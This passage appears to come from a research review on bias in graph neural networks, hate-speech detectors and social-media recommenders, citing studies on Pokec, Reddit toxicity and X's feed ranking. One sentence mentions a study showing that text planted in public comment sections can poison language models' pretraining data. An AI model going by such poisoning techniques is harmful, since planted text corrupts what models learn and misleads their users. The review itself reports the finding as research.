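The difference ν₁ − ν₂ is the factor by which averaging shrinks the distance between the group means. ζ₁ and ζ₂ are the expected neighbourhood sizes in the two groups, including the user. For two groups of equal size and a reasonably large neighbourhood, the condition reduces to roughly (2h − 1)²d > 1, the same threshold as above. The condition is easier to meet when users have more ties or when the groups are closer in size.

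The theorem gives a sufficient condition for amplification, so a network that fails it may still amplify bias. "Bias" here means an upper limit on how much the features reveal about a user's group, so the theorem does not predict whether a model will make more errors for one group than another. Message passing may not amplify bias when similar people have only a weak tendency to connect and users have few neighbours, contrary to the common belief that any such tendency is enough.

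### Message passing on a real social network

Jiang and colleagues report that 95% of ties in Pokec-z, a sample of users from the Slovak social network Pokec, connect people from the same region. With a share that high and groups of equal size, even two neighbours would be enough to satisfy the simplified condition.

Lin, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *BeMap*, tested the effect of message passing on this network. They trained a pair of two-layer neural networks to predict a label from users' features other than region. One was a graph convolutional network, which averages over neighbours. The other was an ordinary network of the same size that processed each user separately. They then froze each network's first layer and trained a simple classifier to predict region from its output.

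Without message passing, the classifier assigned every user to the larger region, even users whose neighbours all came from the smaller one. With message passing, it was much more accurate for users whose neighbours came mostly from the smaller region. Neither network received any user's region as input, but one round of averaging was enough for the classifier to infer it.

The experiment isolates message passing well, but it too measures readability. Lin and colleagues also measured treatment in their main tests, where the graph convolutional network had a statistical parity gap of 8.9 percentage points on Pokec-z. The graph attention network, the type that ConGraT uses as its graph encoder, had a larger gap of 11.6 points. Those tests compared only graph networks, so they do not show how much of either gap came from message passing.

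Lin and colleagues also give a proof that message passing pulls users towards the centre of their own group, and that users with more neighbours move faster. The proof treats each group's centre as fixed, which is true in the calculation above only when all of a user's neighbours belong to the user's own group. In a mixed network the centres move towards each other, so the theorem of Jiang and colleagues is the better guide because it accounts for this movement.

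### Mixed neighbourhoods

A single figure for a whole network, such as 95%, hides large differences between users. Loveland, Zhu and colleagues (2022) examined these differences in *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods*. In a heterophilous neighbourhood, connected people differ. Neighbours can share a user's group but not the label the model has to predict, or the label but not the group.

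The study compared two sets of models. Those that rely on homophily, including the graph attention network, take a weighted average of a user's embedding and the neighbours' embeddings. The others keep the user's own information separate for longer, for example by concatenating it with the neighbours' average, so a later layer can learn to ignore the neighbours' information.

In artificial networks of 1,000 users, the researchers controlled how often ties connected people who shared a group and how often they connected people who shared a label. Both groups were equally likely to have each label, so any unequal treatment had to come from how the models combined neighbours. The models that rely on homophily had the largest gaps between the groups where one group dominated a neighbourhood, especially if neighbours shared the user's group but not the label, or the label but not the group. The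 other models predicted labels better and had smaller gaps in nearly every kind of neighbourhood.

In another test, the researchers weakened the link between users' features and their group. Even with the link at a quarter of its full strength, most gaps in the models that rely on homophily stayed the same or fell by only a couple of percentage points. This agrees with the calculation above, where averaging made a weak signal much easier to detect. Deleting the group label, or most of the features correlated with it, may therefore do little to reduce the gaps if people still tend to connect within their own group.

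The results were less consistent on two real networks: Pokec-n, a second sample from Pokec, and a network of 403 basketball players grouped by nationality. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Network | Models | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-n | Rely on homophily | 66% | 6 | 4 |
| Pokec-n | Rely less on it | 69% | 1 | 2 |
| Basketball | Rely on homophily | 63% | 8 | 6 |
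| Basketball | Rely less on it | 72% | 4 | 11 |

On Pokec-n, the models that rely less on homophily were both fairer and more accurate. On the basketball network, their equal opportunity gap was nearly twice as large, though Loveland and colleagues consider that network too small for firm conclusions about fairness. In tests by Lin and colleagues on Pokec-z, GraphSAGE, one of the designs that keep a user's own information separate, had a parity gap of 7.1 points, compared with 8.9 for the graph convolutional network. The results varied by more than two points between runs, so the difference may be chance.

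### Balanced message passing and its cost

If h is one half, averaging cancels the group signal, so a network that draws equally on both groups should not amplify it. Lin and colleagues propose a method, BeMap, that creates this balance by ignoring some of the ties during training.

Suppose a user's neighbourhood, including the user, contains twelve northerners and three southerners. BeMap keeps all three southerners, samples three of the northerners, and averages over those six people. It draws a new sample in each round of training. The sampling favours neighbours whose own neighbourhoods are balanced, because a second layer also brings in information from neighbours' neighbours. If everyone in the neighbourhood belongs to one group, no sample can be balanced, so BeMap averages over a quarter of the neighbours or four of them, whichever is more. This at least slows the amplification of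 group bias.

Jiang and colleagues' own method, FMP, instead keeps all the ties but adjusts the embeddings after averaging so that the average prediction is similar for both groups. Lin and colleagues compared both methods with a standard graph convolutional network.

| Network | Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | Standard | 70.6% | 8.9 | 7.8 |
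| Pokec-z | BeMap | 68.9% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Pokec-z | FMP | 72.1% | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Basketball | Standard | 72.2% | 4.0 | 13.1 |
| Basketball | BeMap | 67.8% | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Basketball | FMP | 67.6% | 31.4 | 27.2 |

On Pokec-z, BeMap nearly eliminated the parity gap but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points and AUC by more, from 0.764 to 0.723. Favouring neighbours with balanced surroundings made a large difference. When the researchers sampled neighbours uniformly instead, accuracy was 69.7%, but the parity gap was still 5.0 points. On the basketball network, BeMap lowered accuracy by more than four points and hardly changed the parity gap, although it greatly reduced the equal opportunity gap. FMP did well on Pokec-z and very badly on the basketball network, so no method was best on both.

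A platform would need to know every user's group to use BeMap. Many people do not disclose their religion or ethnicity, and *Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning* warns that inferring such traits can itself violate their privacy.

The two gaps also do not fit abuse detection well. If a positive prediction means "abusive", a small equal opportunity gap means that the detector catches similar shares of the abusive users in each group. Harmless users in one group could still be wrongly flagged more often, because this gap does not measure false positive rates. A small parity gap means that the detector flags similar shares of all users in each group, which would be the wrong goal if one group actually posted more abuse. The researchers did not test BeMap on abuse detection.

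### Bias that enters through the text

Text can bring group bias into a model that has no social graph. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, traced political bias from the training text to a detector's errors. They further trained copies of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on left-leaning or right-leaning text from news sites or Reddit communities. Before training, they used a classifier to remove potentially hateful text, so any effect had to come mostly from text that was partisan but not openly abusive.

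The training changed the models' answers to a 62-item political questionnaire. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on a social scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). Most shifts were much smaller. In the RoBERTa experiments, Reddit text moved the social score more than news text did, by an average of 1.60 points compared with 0.64.

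Feng and colleagues then trained each model to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples and settings. The four partisan models performed almost equally well overall, with F1 scores between 80.2 and 81.8 out of 100. The unmodified RoBERTa scored 81.2. The table gives the partisan models' scores for hate speech aimed at some of the ten target groups.

| Target | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
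|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

The researchers conclude that left-leaning models were better at detecting hatred of minorities, and right-leaning models at detecting hatred of dominant groups such as men and white people. The results for Black and LGBTQ+ people support the first claim, with differences of one to two points. Support for the second claim is weaker, because the model trained on right-leaning Reddit text was the best of the four at detecting hatred of white people but the worst at detecting hatred of men. The researchers give no margins of error for individual target groups, and the overall scores varied by a few tenths of a point between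 runs, so the smallest differences may be noise.

The experiment is still good evidence that ordinary partisan text can change which groups a detector protects, because the models differed only in the text they were trained on. Combining the partisan models gave an F1 of 83.6, higher than any one of them achieved alone, but it requires running several models.

*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) supports the first step, from training text to political leaning. Across ten language models and 37 languages, perplexity was higher for texts by far-right and nationalist parties than for those by social-democratic parties. This difference was nearly the same before and after the models were trained to follow instructions, so it probably comes from the original training text. Perplexity also correlated with how well the models translated the texts.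 The study did not cover hate speech.

Two later studies examined hate speech detection with newer models, but neither replicates the experiment by Feng and colleagues, because both changed the models' instructions instead of their training. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) told models to adopt personas from the extremes of the political questionnaire and then classify 10,000 statements. The personas hardly changed accuracy, but they did change how often the models flagged statements. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B flagged 31.5% of the statements with authoritarian right-wing personas and 36.7% with libertarian left-wing ones. With the left-wing personas, it caught more of the hate speech (83.5% against 73.8%) but also raised more false alarms.

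Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found in *Navigating the digital spectrum* that political personas had only modest effects on hate speech detection by eight models from Google and Alibaba. The target of the abuse mattered more. With no persona, the average AUC was 0.69 for hate speech aimed at LGBTQ+ people, but only 0.57 for women and 0.58 for Black people. Every model did worst on hate speech aimed at either women or Black people. A detector can therefore protect some groups much less well than others even if nobody deliberately gave it a political leaning.

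These differences concern the targets of hate speech. A detector can also treat writers unequally, for instance by flagging harmless posts in a minority dialect.

### When ties and text are combined

The experiments on Pokec did not train a language model on posts, and Feng and colleagues did not use social ties. A model trained on both posts and ties could learn bias from each. *Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning*, which cites papers from as late as 2026, lists 15 methods for making newer types of graph model fairer, but none of them is designed for models that combine graphs with large language models.

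The survey gives reasons to doubt that existing remedies for bias would work for language models that are given graphs. Methods that regulate message passing do not directly apply when a language model receives information about the graph through a prompt. The wording of the prompt can also bias the result, for example if it contains "waitress" instead of "waiter", and adding a graph does not remove bias that the model has already learned.

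They could also fall short in a model such as ConGraT, which does use message passing. Even if its developers balanced every user's neighbours by region, as BeMap does, training would still reward the model for storing region wherever that helped match users to their posts. The graph encoder could learn region from the text of users' profiles, so region might still be readable from the embeddings even though the ties no longer amplified it.

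## Why social media data is the most exposed

Brannon and colleagues based their warning about social media on how common abuse is there, citing the Pew Research Center's 2021 survey and a study from the same year by Saveski, Roy and Roy on toxic conversations on Twitter. However common abuse is, a joint model learns it from the graph only if it correlates with the ties between users, and the model can learn only from the users and posts that its developers collected. The frequency of harassment is also a poor measure of group bias, which can come from polite text.

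### People, posts and accounts

In September 2020, Pew surveyed 10,093 US adults about online harassment. Vogels reported that 41% had been targets at some point, the same share as in 2017. The share who had experienced severe forms, such as stalking or physical threats, rose from 18% to 25% over those three years. Of those who had been harassed, 75% said their most recent experience was on social media, while 25% named forums or discussion sites and 24% named texting or messaging apps. People could give more than one answer. These figures support Brannon and colleagues, but they don't account for how much time people spend in each place.

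Later surveys used different questions, so they do not form a trend with Pew's. The annual survey of Americans by the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, found that 56% had experienced online hate or harassment in their lifetimes (ADL, 2024). It also found that 22% had experienced severe harassment on social media in the preceding 12 months, up from 18% a year earlier. *Online Abuse Against American Women is Escalating* (2026), a survey of 10,000 women by the privacy company Incogni and the National Organization for Women, found that 27% had experienced online abuse. That is lower than the 38% of women in Pew's survey, but Incogni's figure had risen since the year before. The gap between the two surveys is probably due more to the wording of the questions than to any real decline.

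In February 2026, the UK communications regulator Ofcom (2026) surveyed 4,443 adults about seeing hateful content online, rather than being targeted by it. It found that 77% of adult internet users had come across such content in the previous year, and 58% said they saw it every week. The yearly figure was 85% among people from minority ethnic groups and 90% among LGBTQ+ adults.

These figures are all shares of people, but a model trains on posts. Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022) measured posts and accounts directly in *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*. They collected 2.2 billion Reddit comments from January 2020 to June 2021 and used Perspective API to score the English ones of moderate length.

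| Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US adults ever harassed online | 41% | Vogels |
| UK adult internet users who saw hateful content in a year | 77% | Ofcom |
| Reddit accounts that posted in a thread with a toxic comment | 55.2% | Kumar and colleagues |
| Reddit accounts that posted a severely toxic comment | 3.1% | Kumar and colleagues |
| Reddit comments that were toxic | 0.8% | Kumar and colleagues |

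The high and low figures are compatible. If 0.8% of comments are toxic, someone who reads 200 comments chosen at random has an 80% chance of seeing at least one toxic comment (1 − 0.992²⁰⁰). Most users can therefore encounter abuse even when more than 99% of comments are not toxic.

Hatred of social groups is rarer still. Kumar and colleagues read a sample of 500 toxic comments and classified 63.4% as insults and 14.2% as attacks on an identity. Half of the identity attacks were about political views, so attacks on race, sexual orientation, religion or gender made up only about 7% of toxic comments. That estimate is based on a few dozen examples.

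### How small the abusive minority is

*Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) reports three surveys in which participants guessed, on average, that 41% of Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment. Kumar and colleagues had found that 3.1% had. The paper concludes that small, highly active groups produce most harmful content. It also cites research that attributed 74% of conflict on Reddit to 1% of communities, and 60% of hateful speech on Twitter to a small right-wing community.

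The Reddit figures are weaker evidence of concentration than they look. Kumar and colleagues first labelled an account abusive if any of its comments scored above 0.9 for severe toxicity. They then lowered the threshold to 0.8, but only for comments from those accounts. By definition, all the toxic comments in the study come from 3.1% of accounts. This choice was reasonable because, when the researchers checked comments above 0.8 by hand, 72% of those from abusive accounts were toxic, compared with 29% of those from other accounts. But that 29% means the study left out some toxic comments from other accounts.

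The abusive accounts also wrote 33.3% of all comments on Reddit, counting both toxic and harmless ones. Most of their comments were harmless, and for the typical abusive account only 2.9% were toxic.

The size of the minority depends heavily on the threshold. Lee and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the share of accounts with at least one severely toxic comment rose from 3.1% at a threshold of 0.9 to 13.9% at 0.8 and 33.1% at 0.5. The looser thresholds flag many harmless comments, and the strictest misses most toxic ones. On a separate set of 16,000 human-rated comments, the 0.9 threshold had a precision of 0.75 but an F1 of 0.02, which implies a recall of about 1%.

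The most hostile accounts don't write most of the abuse. Kumar and colleagues sorted about half of the abusive accounts into three classes by behaviour. "Occasional abusers", whose comments were rarely toxic, made up 72% of these accounts and wrote about 70% of the toxic comments. "Serial abusers" made up 4.3% and wrote only 3.1%, because they posted little. However, about 16,000 accounts posted at least 100 toxic comments each, so roughly 0.05% of all accounts wrote more than a tenth of the toxic comments in the study.

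Most social media users never post anything severely toxic, so widespread hostility does not explain why the data is exposed. What a model learns depends on whether its training data includes the hostile accounts, how consistently hostile they are, and whom they are connected to.

### Why concentration makes rare abuse easier to learn

Suppose a network has 1,000 users with 20 posts each, and 1% of the posts, or 200, are abusive. Those posts could come from 200 users who each wrote one, or from ten users who wrote only abusive posts. ConGraT learns by matching posts to their authors in batches of up to 36 users, so the table shows how many other abusive users would share a batch with the author of an abusive post in each case.

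| | Abuse spread out | Abuse concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Users with abusive posts | 200 | 10 |
| Abusive posts per such user | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Such users among the other 35 in a batch, on average | 7 | 0.3 |

Hostility is a poor clue to authorship when abuse is spread across many users, because about eight people in the batch have written something abusive and 19 of the true author's 20 posts show no sign of it. If abuse is concentrated among a few users, the author of an abusive post is the only abusive user in the batch 72% of the time, so recognising a hostile style is often enough to identify them. Training therefore rewards the model much more for learning that style in the second network, even though both contain the same small amount of abuse. The reward is still limited, because hostility helps with only one post in 100.

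So far, the model could succeed by memorising ten individuals. The graph adds useful information if those individuals are connected. Suppose every user has 20 ties and the ten abusive users all know each other. Then 9 of each abusive user's 20 neighbours (45%) are abusive, compared with an average of about 0.6% for harmless users. After one round of message passing, the abusive signal would be about 80 times stronger for the abusive group than for harmless users. The model could also extend the pattern to an eleventh member who was not in the training data. If the ten were scattered at random instead, about 1% of everyone's neighbours would be abusive, and averaging over neighbours would not help distinguish the abusive users.

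A dataset can also mislead researchers if a handful of people wrote all the abuse in it, because a model may learn those people's favourite topics and phrases instead of abuse in general. The experiment by Mishra, Yannakoudakis and colleagues carried that risk, since its racist tweets came from only five users.

### Whether abusive users are connected

Ties in the same social network can reflect both shared hatred and shared ethnicity, so a model trained on the network may learn either pattern or confuse the two. *Tackling racial bias in automated online hate detection* (2022) cites several studies in which hateful users formed dense clusters of like-minded people. One found that racism on Twitter flourishes when offenders have racist peers to motivate them. Another argued that removing posts does little against such clusters, because the committed users remain and recruit others. The paper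 also cites evidence that African-American users tend to connect with one another.

Kumar and colleagues found much weaker clustering on Reddit. They built a graph of 22.2 million accounts, linking two accounts if one had replied to the other, and calculated its assortativity, which runs from −1 if accounts interact only with unlike accounts to 1 if they interact only with similar ones. When accounts were classed as abusive or non-abusive, it was 0.05. Abusive accounts made up 39% of an abusive account's connections and 29.6% of a non-abusive account's, a fairly small difference. Both shares are high because abusive accounts had replied to far more accounts, a median of 63 compared with three for everyone else.

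Most abuse on Reddit also came from strangers. Three quarters of the people who received a toxic reply had never interacted with any of the accounts that attacked them, and 95.6% of toxic interactions were not repeated between the same two accounts. But 7.2% of recipients faced repeated attacks from the same account, and 3.3% received toxic replies from several accounts to a single comment. One comment expressing doubts about vaccines received 74 toxic replies.

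Both sets of findings can be true because they concern different people and different ties. Committed racists may seek each other out, but someone who loses their temper once in 18 months has no reason to. Following or retweeting someone often signals interest or agreement, while a reply may be an insult. On a reply graph, message passing could move a victim's embedding towards the attacker's. Of the people who received toxic replies, 71.3% had no severely toxic comments of their own.

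Communities may indicate abuse better than individual ties do. On Reddit, the typical abusive account posted toxic comments in only 13% of the subreddits (topic-based communities) where it was active, and some small subreddits consisted entirely of abusive accounts. A model such as SocialBERT, which has an embedding for each group instead of each user, might therefore pick up hostility that a graph of replies obscures.

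### Citations, hyperlinks and discussion pages

Brannon and colleagues also trained ConGraT on 19,716 medical papers about diabetes, linked by citations, and on 9,214 Wikipedia articles about subjects such as robots and spacecraft, linked by hyperlinks. An edge in these graphs records a reference from one text to another, not a conversation between people, so it cannot connect a harasser with a target. Insults are also unlikely to appear in an abstract or an encyclopaedia's introduction.

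ConGraT's joint training nevertheless connected ties and text more closely in both of these networks than on Twitter. Social media data is more exposed because it contains more abuse for a model to learn. This reasoning works less well for group bias, because an encyclopaedia's biographies could describe men and women differently, and link to them differently, without using hostile language.

Wikipedia also has conversations, on the discussion pages where editors argue over articles. *When Large Language Models Do Not Work* (Chen and Yu, 2025) uses comments from these pages, each rated by about ten people. Raters marked 13.5% of 115,705 comments as personal attacks and 11.5% of 159,463 as toxic. Datasets of people talking to each other are therefore exposed to abuse, whether or not they come from a social network. The choice of edges also matters, because a graph that connects comments with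 similar wording, as this one does, contains no information about who was arguing with whom.

The toxicity rates for Wikipedia's discussion pages and Reddit, which differ by a factor of 14, aren't directly comparable because the two studies measured toxicity differently. A dataset's share of toxic comments also overstates their prevalence on a site if its creators sought out toxic comments. Suppose 8 of every 1,000 comments on a site are toxic. If researchers keep all eight but only one in 20 of the others, they have about 58 comments, and 14% are toxic. This kind of sampling gives a detector enough toxic examples to learn from. Kumar and colleagues also deliberately included few harmless comments in the 16,000 rated Reddit comments they used to choose their threshold.

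### What selection does to a training set

Researchers often keep only popular users or groups, which can lower or raise the share of abuse in the data. ConGraT's sample of public figures probably contains less abuse than Twitter as a whole. On Reddit, abusive accounts had received replies from a median of 67 accounts, compared with three for other accounts, so keeping only well-connected accounts would over-represent abusive ones. Most of the subreddits that Kumar and colleagues describe as hotspots of toxicity had tens or hundreds of users, so a minimum of 5,000 members, like the one for SocialBERT, would exclude them.

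A limit on posts per person, like ConGraT's 20 tweets, can also reduce the amount of abuse in the data. Taking the same number of comments from every Reddit account would cut the abusive accounts' share of the text from 33.3% to 3.1%, and the share of toxic comments to well below 0.8%.

The date when data is collected can affect whether a model links a place with abuse. After the murder of George Floyd in Minneapolis in May 2020, the share of toxic comments across Reddit rose from 0.7% to 0.9%, but the number in the city's subreddit increased nearly a hundredfold. About a quarter of the accounts that posted them had never posted there before. A model trained on that week's data could associate Minneapolis with hostility that partly came from outsiders.

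Moderation changes the kind of abuse in the data as well as the amount. Suppose a platform has 100 abusive posts, 70 explicit and 30 implicit, and its moderators remove 60 of the explicit ones but only three of the implicit ones. The total falls to 37, but the implicit share rises from 30% to 73%. The dataset looks much cleaner, but most of the remaining abuse is the kind that is hardest to filter. If moderators wrongly remove harmless posts in a minority dialect, the training data will also contain fewer ordinary examples of that dialect. Banning users removes their ties along with their posts, which can break up or hide a cluster in the graph.

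Outsiders can also influence the data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) showed that text planted in public comment sections can end up in language models' training data.

Users and moderators keep deleting posts after researchers publish their work. Brannon and colleagues' agreement with Twitter let them release the tweets' IDs, which other researchers can use to download the text. Anyone who rebuilds the dataset this way will miss the tweets deleted since then. Kumar and colleagues instead used a third-party archive, and their data still included comments from a far-right subreddit that Reddit had banned. Two models trained on posts from the same platform and period could therefore learn from quite different amounts of abuse.

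## Recommending people, communities and posts

A model can reproduce an abusive pattern through its recommendations, without generating any text. Link prediction estimates which missing ties are likely, and a platform can recommend the most likely ones as accounts to follow or communities to join. If hostile users in the training data mostly follow one another, accurate predictions will lead the platform to recommend more of them to each other and to people loosely connected to them.

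### From two ties to a third

Suppose Fay joins a network and follows a gardener, a cousin and a football fan. The cousin and the fan belong to a circle that harasses immigrants, but Fay follows them for other reasons. In this simplified example, each person's embedding has two numbers, the first for closeness to gardeners and the second for closeness to the hostile circle. The gardener's embedding is (1, 0), and the cousin's and the fan's are both (0, 1). Fay's is the average of the three, (0.33, 0.67).

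The model scores each account that Fay does not follow by taking the dot product of the account's embedding and Fay's. For another member of the hostile circle, whose embedding is (0.1, 0.9), the score is 0.33 × 0.1 + 0.67 × 0.9 = 0.63. The platform recommends the accounts with the highest scores to Fay.

| Candidate | Embedding | Score | Score after Fay accepts the first offer |
|---|---|---|---|
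| Other members of the hostile circle | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Local newspaper | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Another gardener | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.37 | 0.32 |

If Fay accepts, the new tie moves Fay's average to (0.28, 0.73), and the rest of the circle scores even higher. The calculation uses neither the text of posts nor Fay's reasons for following anyone. It would likewise recommend a third gardener to someone who followed two. The harm therefore depends on how closely hostile users cluster in the graph. Kumar and colleagues found only weak clustering among accounts that reply to each other on Reddit, so predictions from that graph would do less to bring abusive users together.

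### Twitter's embeddings of users and tweets

El-Kishky, Markovich and colleagues (2022), in *TwHIN*, described embeddings that Twitter used in its products. Their graph had more than a billion nodes, including users, tweets and advertisements, and more than 100 billion edges for actions such as following, liking, replying and retweeting. The model scores a possible tie as

f(s, r, t) = (θₛ + θᵣ) · θₜ

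Here θₛ is the embedding of the user who would act, and θₜ is the embedding of the account or tweet at the other end. The model also learns an embedding θᵣ for each type of action, so the same pair can score high for a reply and low for a follow. To create false ties for training, the researchers replaced one end of a real tie with another node of the same type. Training then looks for embeddings that give real ties high scores and false ties low ones:

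maximise Σₑ [log σ(f(e)) + Σₑ′ log σ(−f(e′))]

The function σ converts a score into a number between 0 and 1, e is a real tie, and e′ is a false tie made from e.

TwHIN learns from ties and engagement but not from the text of tweets, so it is not a joint graph-text model. It treats angry and friendly replies as the same kind of edge. If a user argues with hostile accounts, the model could therefore predict more contact with them.

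For account suggestions, El-Kishky and colleagues found that a single embedding represented a user's interests poorly. They grouped the accounts that could be suggested into clusters and drew suggestions from the clusters a user engaged with most, in proportion to that engagement. Recall in the top ten suggestions rose from 0.58% to 3.70%. But this method could also suggest more hostile accounts to someone like Fay. A minor interest in a hostile group might barely affect a single average embedding, but if the group forms its own cluster and accounts for a tenth of Fay's engagement, about a tenth of the suggestions could come from it. The study did not examine whether the suggested accounts were abusive.

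The TwHIN paper tested whether an embedding of a tweet's author helps detect offensive tweets. It measured accuracy by PR-AUC, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. On one collection of tweets, adding the author's embedding to a text model raised PR-AUC from 0.469 to 0.516. On another, where offensive tweets were very common, PR-AUC fell slightly, from 0.727 to 0.717. TwHIN was trained without labels for offensive content, so the first result is evidence that ties on Twitter contained some information about who posted offensive tweets. A recommender using these embeddings could therefore act on that information, even if nobody designed it to.

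### Recommending communities with GASTON

Researchers also train joint models to predict ties. Part of GASTON's training teaches it to give real ties between users, posts and communities higher dot products than false ones. Wloch and colleagues then tested how well GASTON recommends subreddits.

The evaluation used NDCG@10, which measures how many of the right communities appear in the top ten, with more credit for higher positions. Scores range from 0 for a list with no right communities to 1 for a perfect list. GASTON scored 0.055 and OMCA, an earlier joint model, scored 0.011. A model would also score about 0.055 if it gave one user in 18 a perfect list and everyone else a list with no right communities.

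The low scores partly reflect the data. The median user in the validation set had been active in only two communities, which gives a model little information for predicting others. The test also counts a recommendation as wrong if the user has never visited the community, even if they would have liked it. A platform could check by recommending the community to them, but the researchers had only records of past activity.

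Much of GASTON's advantage came from a newer text encoder. With the same encoder as OMCA, it scored 0.033. GASTON's starting embeddings for communities reflect who their members are, and replacing them with averages of the posts made little difference (0.052). Better text processing can therefore improve predictions of where people will go, which is one reason to combine text with ties.

Wloch and colleagues suggest that GASTON placed r/TumblrInAction, a subreddit that Reddit banned for hate speech, near other controversial communities with overlapping members. This closeness could help a detector, but it could also lead a recommender to offer one of these communities to members of another. Wloch and colleagues did not measure how often GASTON recommended hostile communities.

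### How X chooses and ranks posts

X, as Twitter has been called since 2023, has published code for its "For You" feed. TwHIN does not appear in the description that accompanied the May 2026 release, but the system still compares embeddings by dot product. According to X (2026), it works in stages:

1. It collects recent posts from accounts the user follows.
2. One network turns the user's details and past engagement into an embedding, and another does the same for posts across the platform. The posts with the highest dot products join the candidates, including posts by strangers.
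3. A larger model, based on xAI's Grok, predicts how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions, such as liking, replying, blocking the author or reporting the post.
4. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones.
5. After adjustments, for example to avoid showing too many posts by one author, it selects the highest-scoring posts and removes those that break rules on matters such as spam and violence.

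The weights can change which post wins even if every embedding and prediction stays the same. The figures below are invented.

| | Post about a river clean-up | Insulting post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like (weight 1) | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of a reply (weight 10) | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of "not interested" | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Score if "not interested" has weight −50 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Score if "not interested" has weight −100 | 0.10 | −0.06 |

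With the smaller penalty, the insulting post ranks first because it is likely to provoke replies. Doubling the penalty puts the clean-up first.

X published its actual weights on August 13, 2026. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as liking it. Mick, a user who follows the releases, wrote in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by December the predicted chance of "not interested" had a weight of −55.72, down from −43.2 in August, while a like had a weight of 0.708. Mick also found new labels meant to remove the credit for predicted replies from posts that fish for replies, though the public code did not show whether X had fully switched this on.

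Published weights do not show everything a ranking model has learned. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* argues that political preferences once visible in the code now lie in the trained model, because populist and right-wing accounts attract many reactions through insults and outrage. This is a plausible account of how the bias could arise, but its size has to be measured on real feeds.

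### Experiments on feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured hostility most directly, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets in each user's personalised timeline, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated the two sets mixed together in random order.

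The table shows how the engagement timeline differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings vary.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 SD |
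| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 SD |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 SD |

GPT-4's ratings showed the same pattern, which makes it less likely that the findings came only from participants misreading the authors. But the study measured political hostility, which overlaps only partly with abuse or hate speech. It also compared complete timelines, and the engagement timeline differed in its weights, predictions and available posts, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of embeddings.

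The weights are a plausible cause. In code that Twitter released soon after the experiment, a reply apparently counted as much as 27 retweets, according to a reading quoted in CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*. Many replies are objections, so this weighting could promote posts that people object to. A later study of 715 X users, described in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), found that X was more likely to amplify posts into users' "For You" feeds if they conflicted with the users' stated values. The researchers attribute this to the system treating all engagement as interest.

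Hostile content can also keep people on a platform. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to hide toxic content from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those users spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements, so a system trained to increase engagement may learn to favour toxic content. Their own posts were also less toxic. A feed that shows more toxic content could therefore add to the abuse in the data used to train later models.

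For ten days before the 2024 US election, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers. They used a language model to find posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards political opponents, then moved these posts up for some participants and down for others, without hiding any. Participants felt warmer towards the opposing party when they saw fewer of these posts, and colder when they saw more. The experiment shows that the order of a feed can affect attitudes, but it does not measure how much hostility X's own system adds, because the researchers changed the order themselves.

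A feed may also change the social graph. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to an algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the algorithmic feed made users more active and more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had little effect on whom people followed. If the same happened with hostile accounts, turning off the ranking would leave those follows in the graph, and the next link prediction model would learn from them. The experiment did not test this, and following an activist is not evidence of abuse.

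### Users' choices and evidence against amplification

People also seek out hostile content. Milli and colleagues cite research finding that YouTube viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites rather than recommendations. A chronological feed reflects users' choices of whom to follow, but users may still prefer the angriest posts from those accounts.

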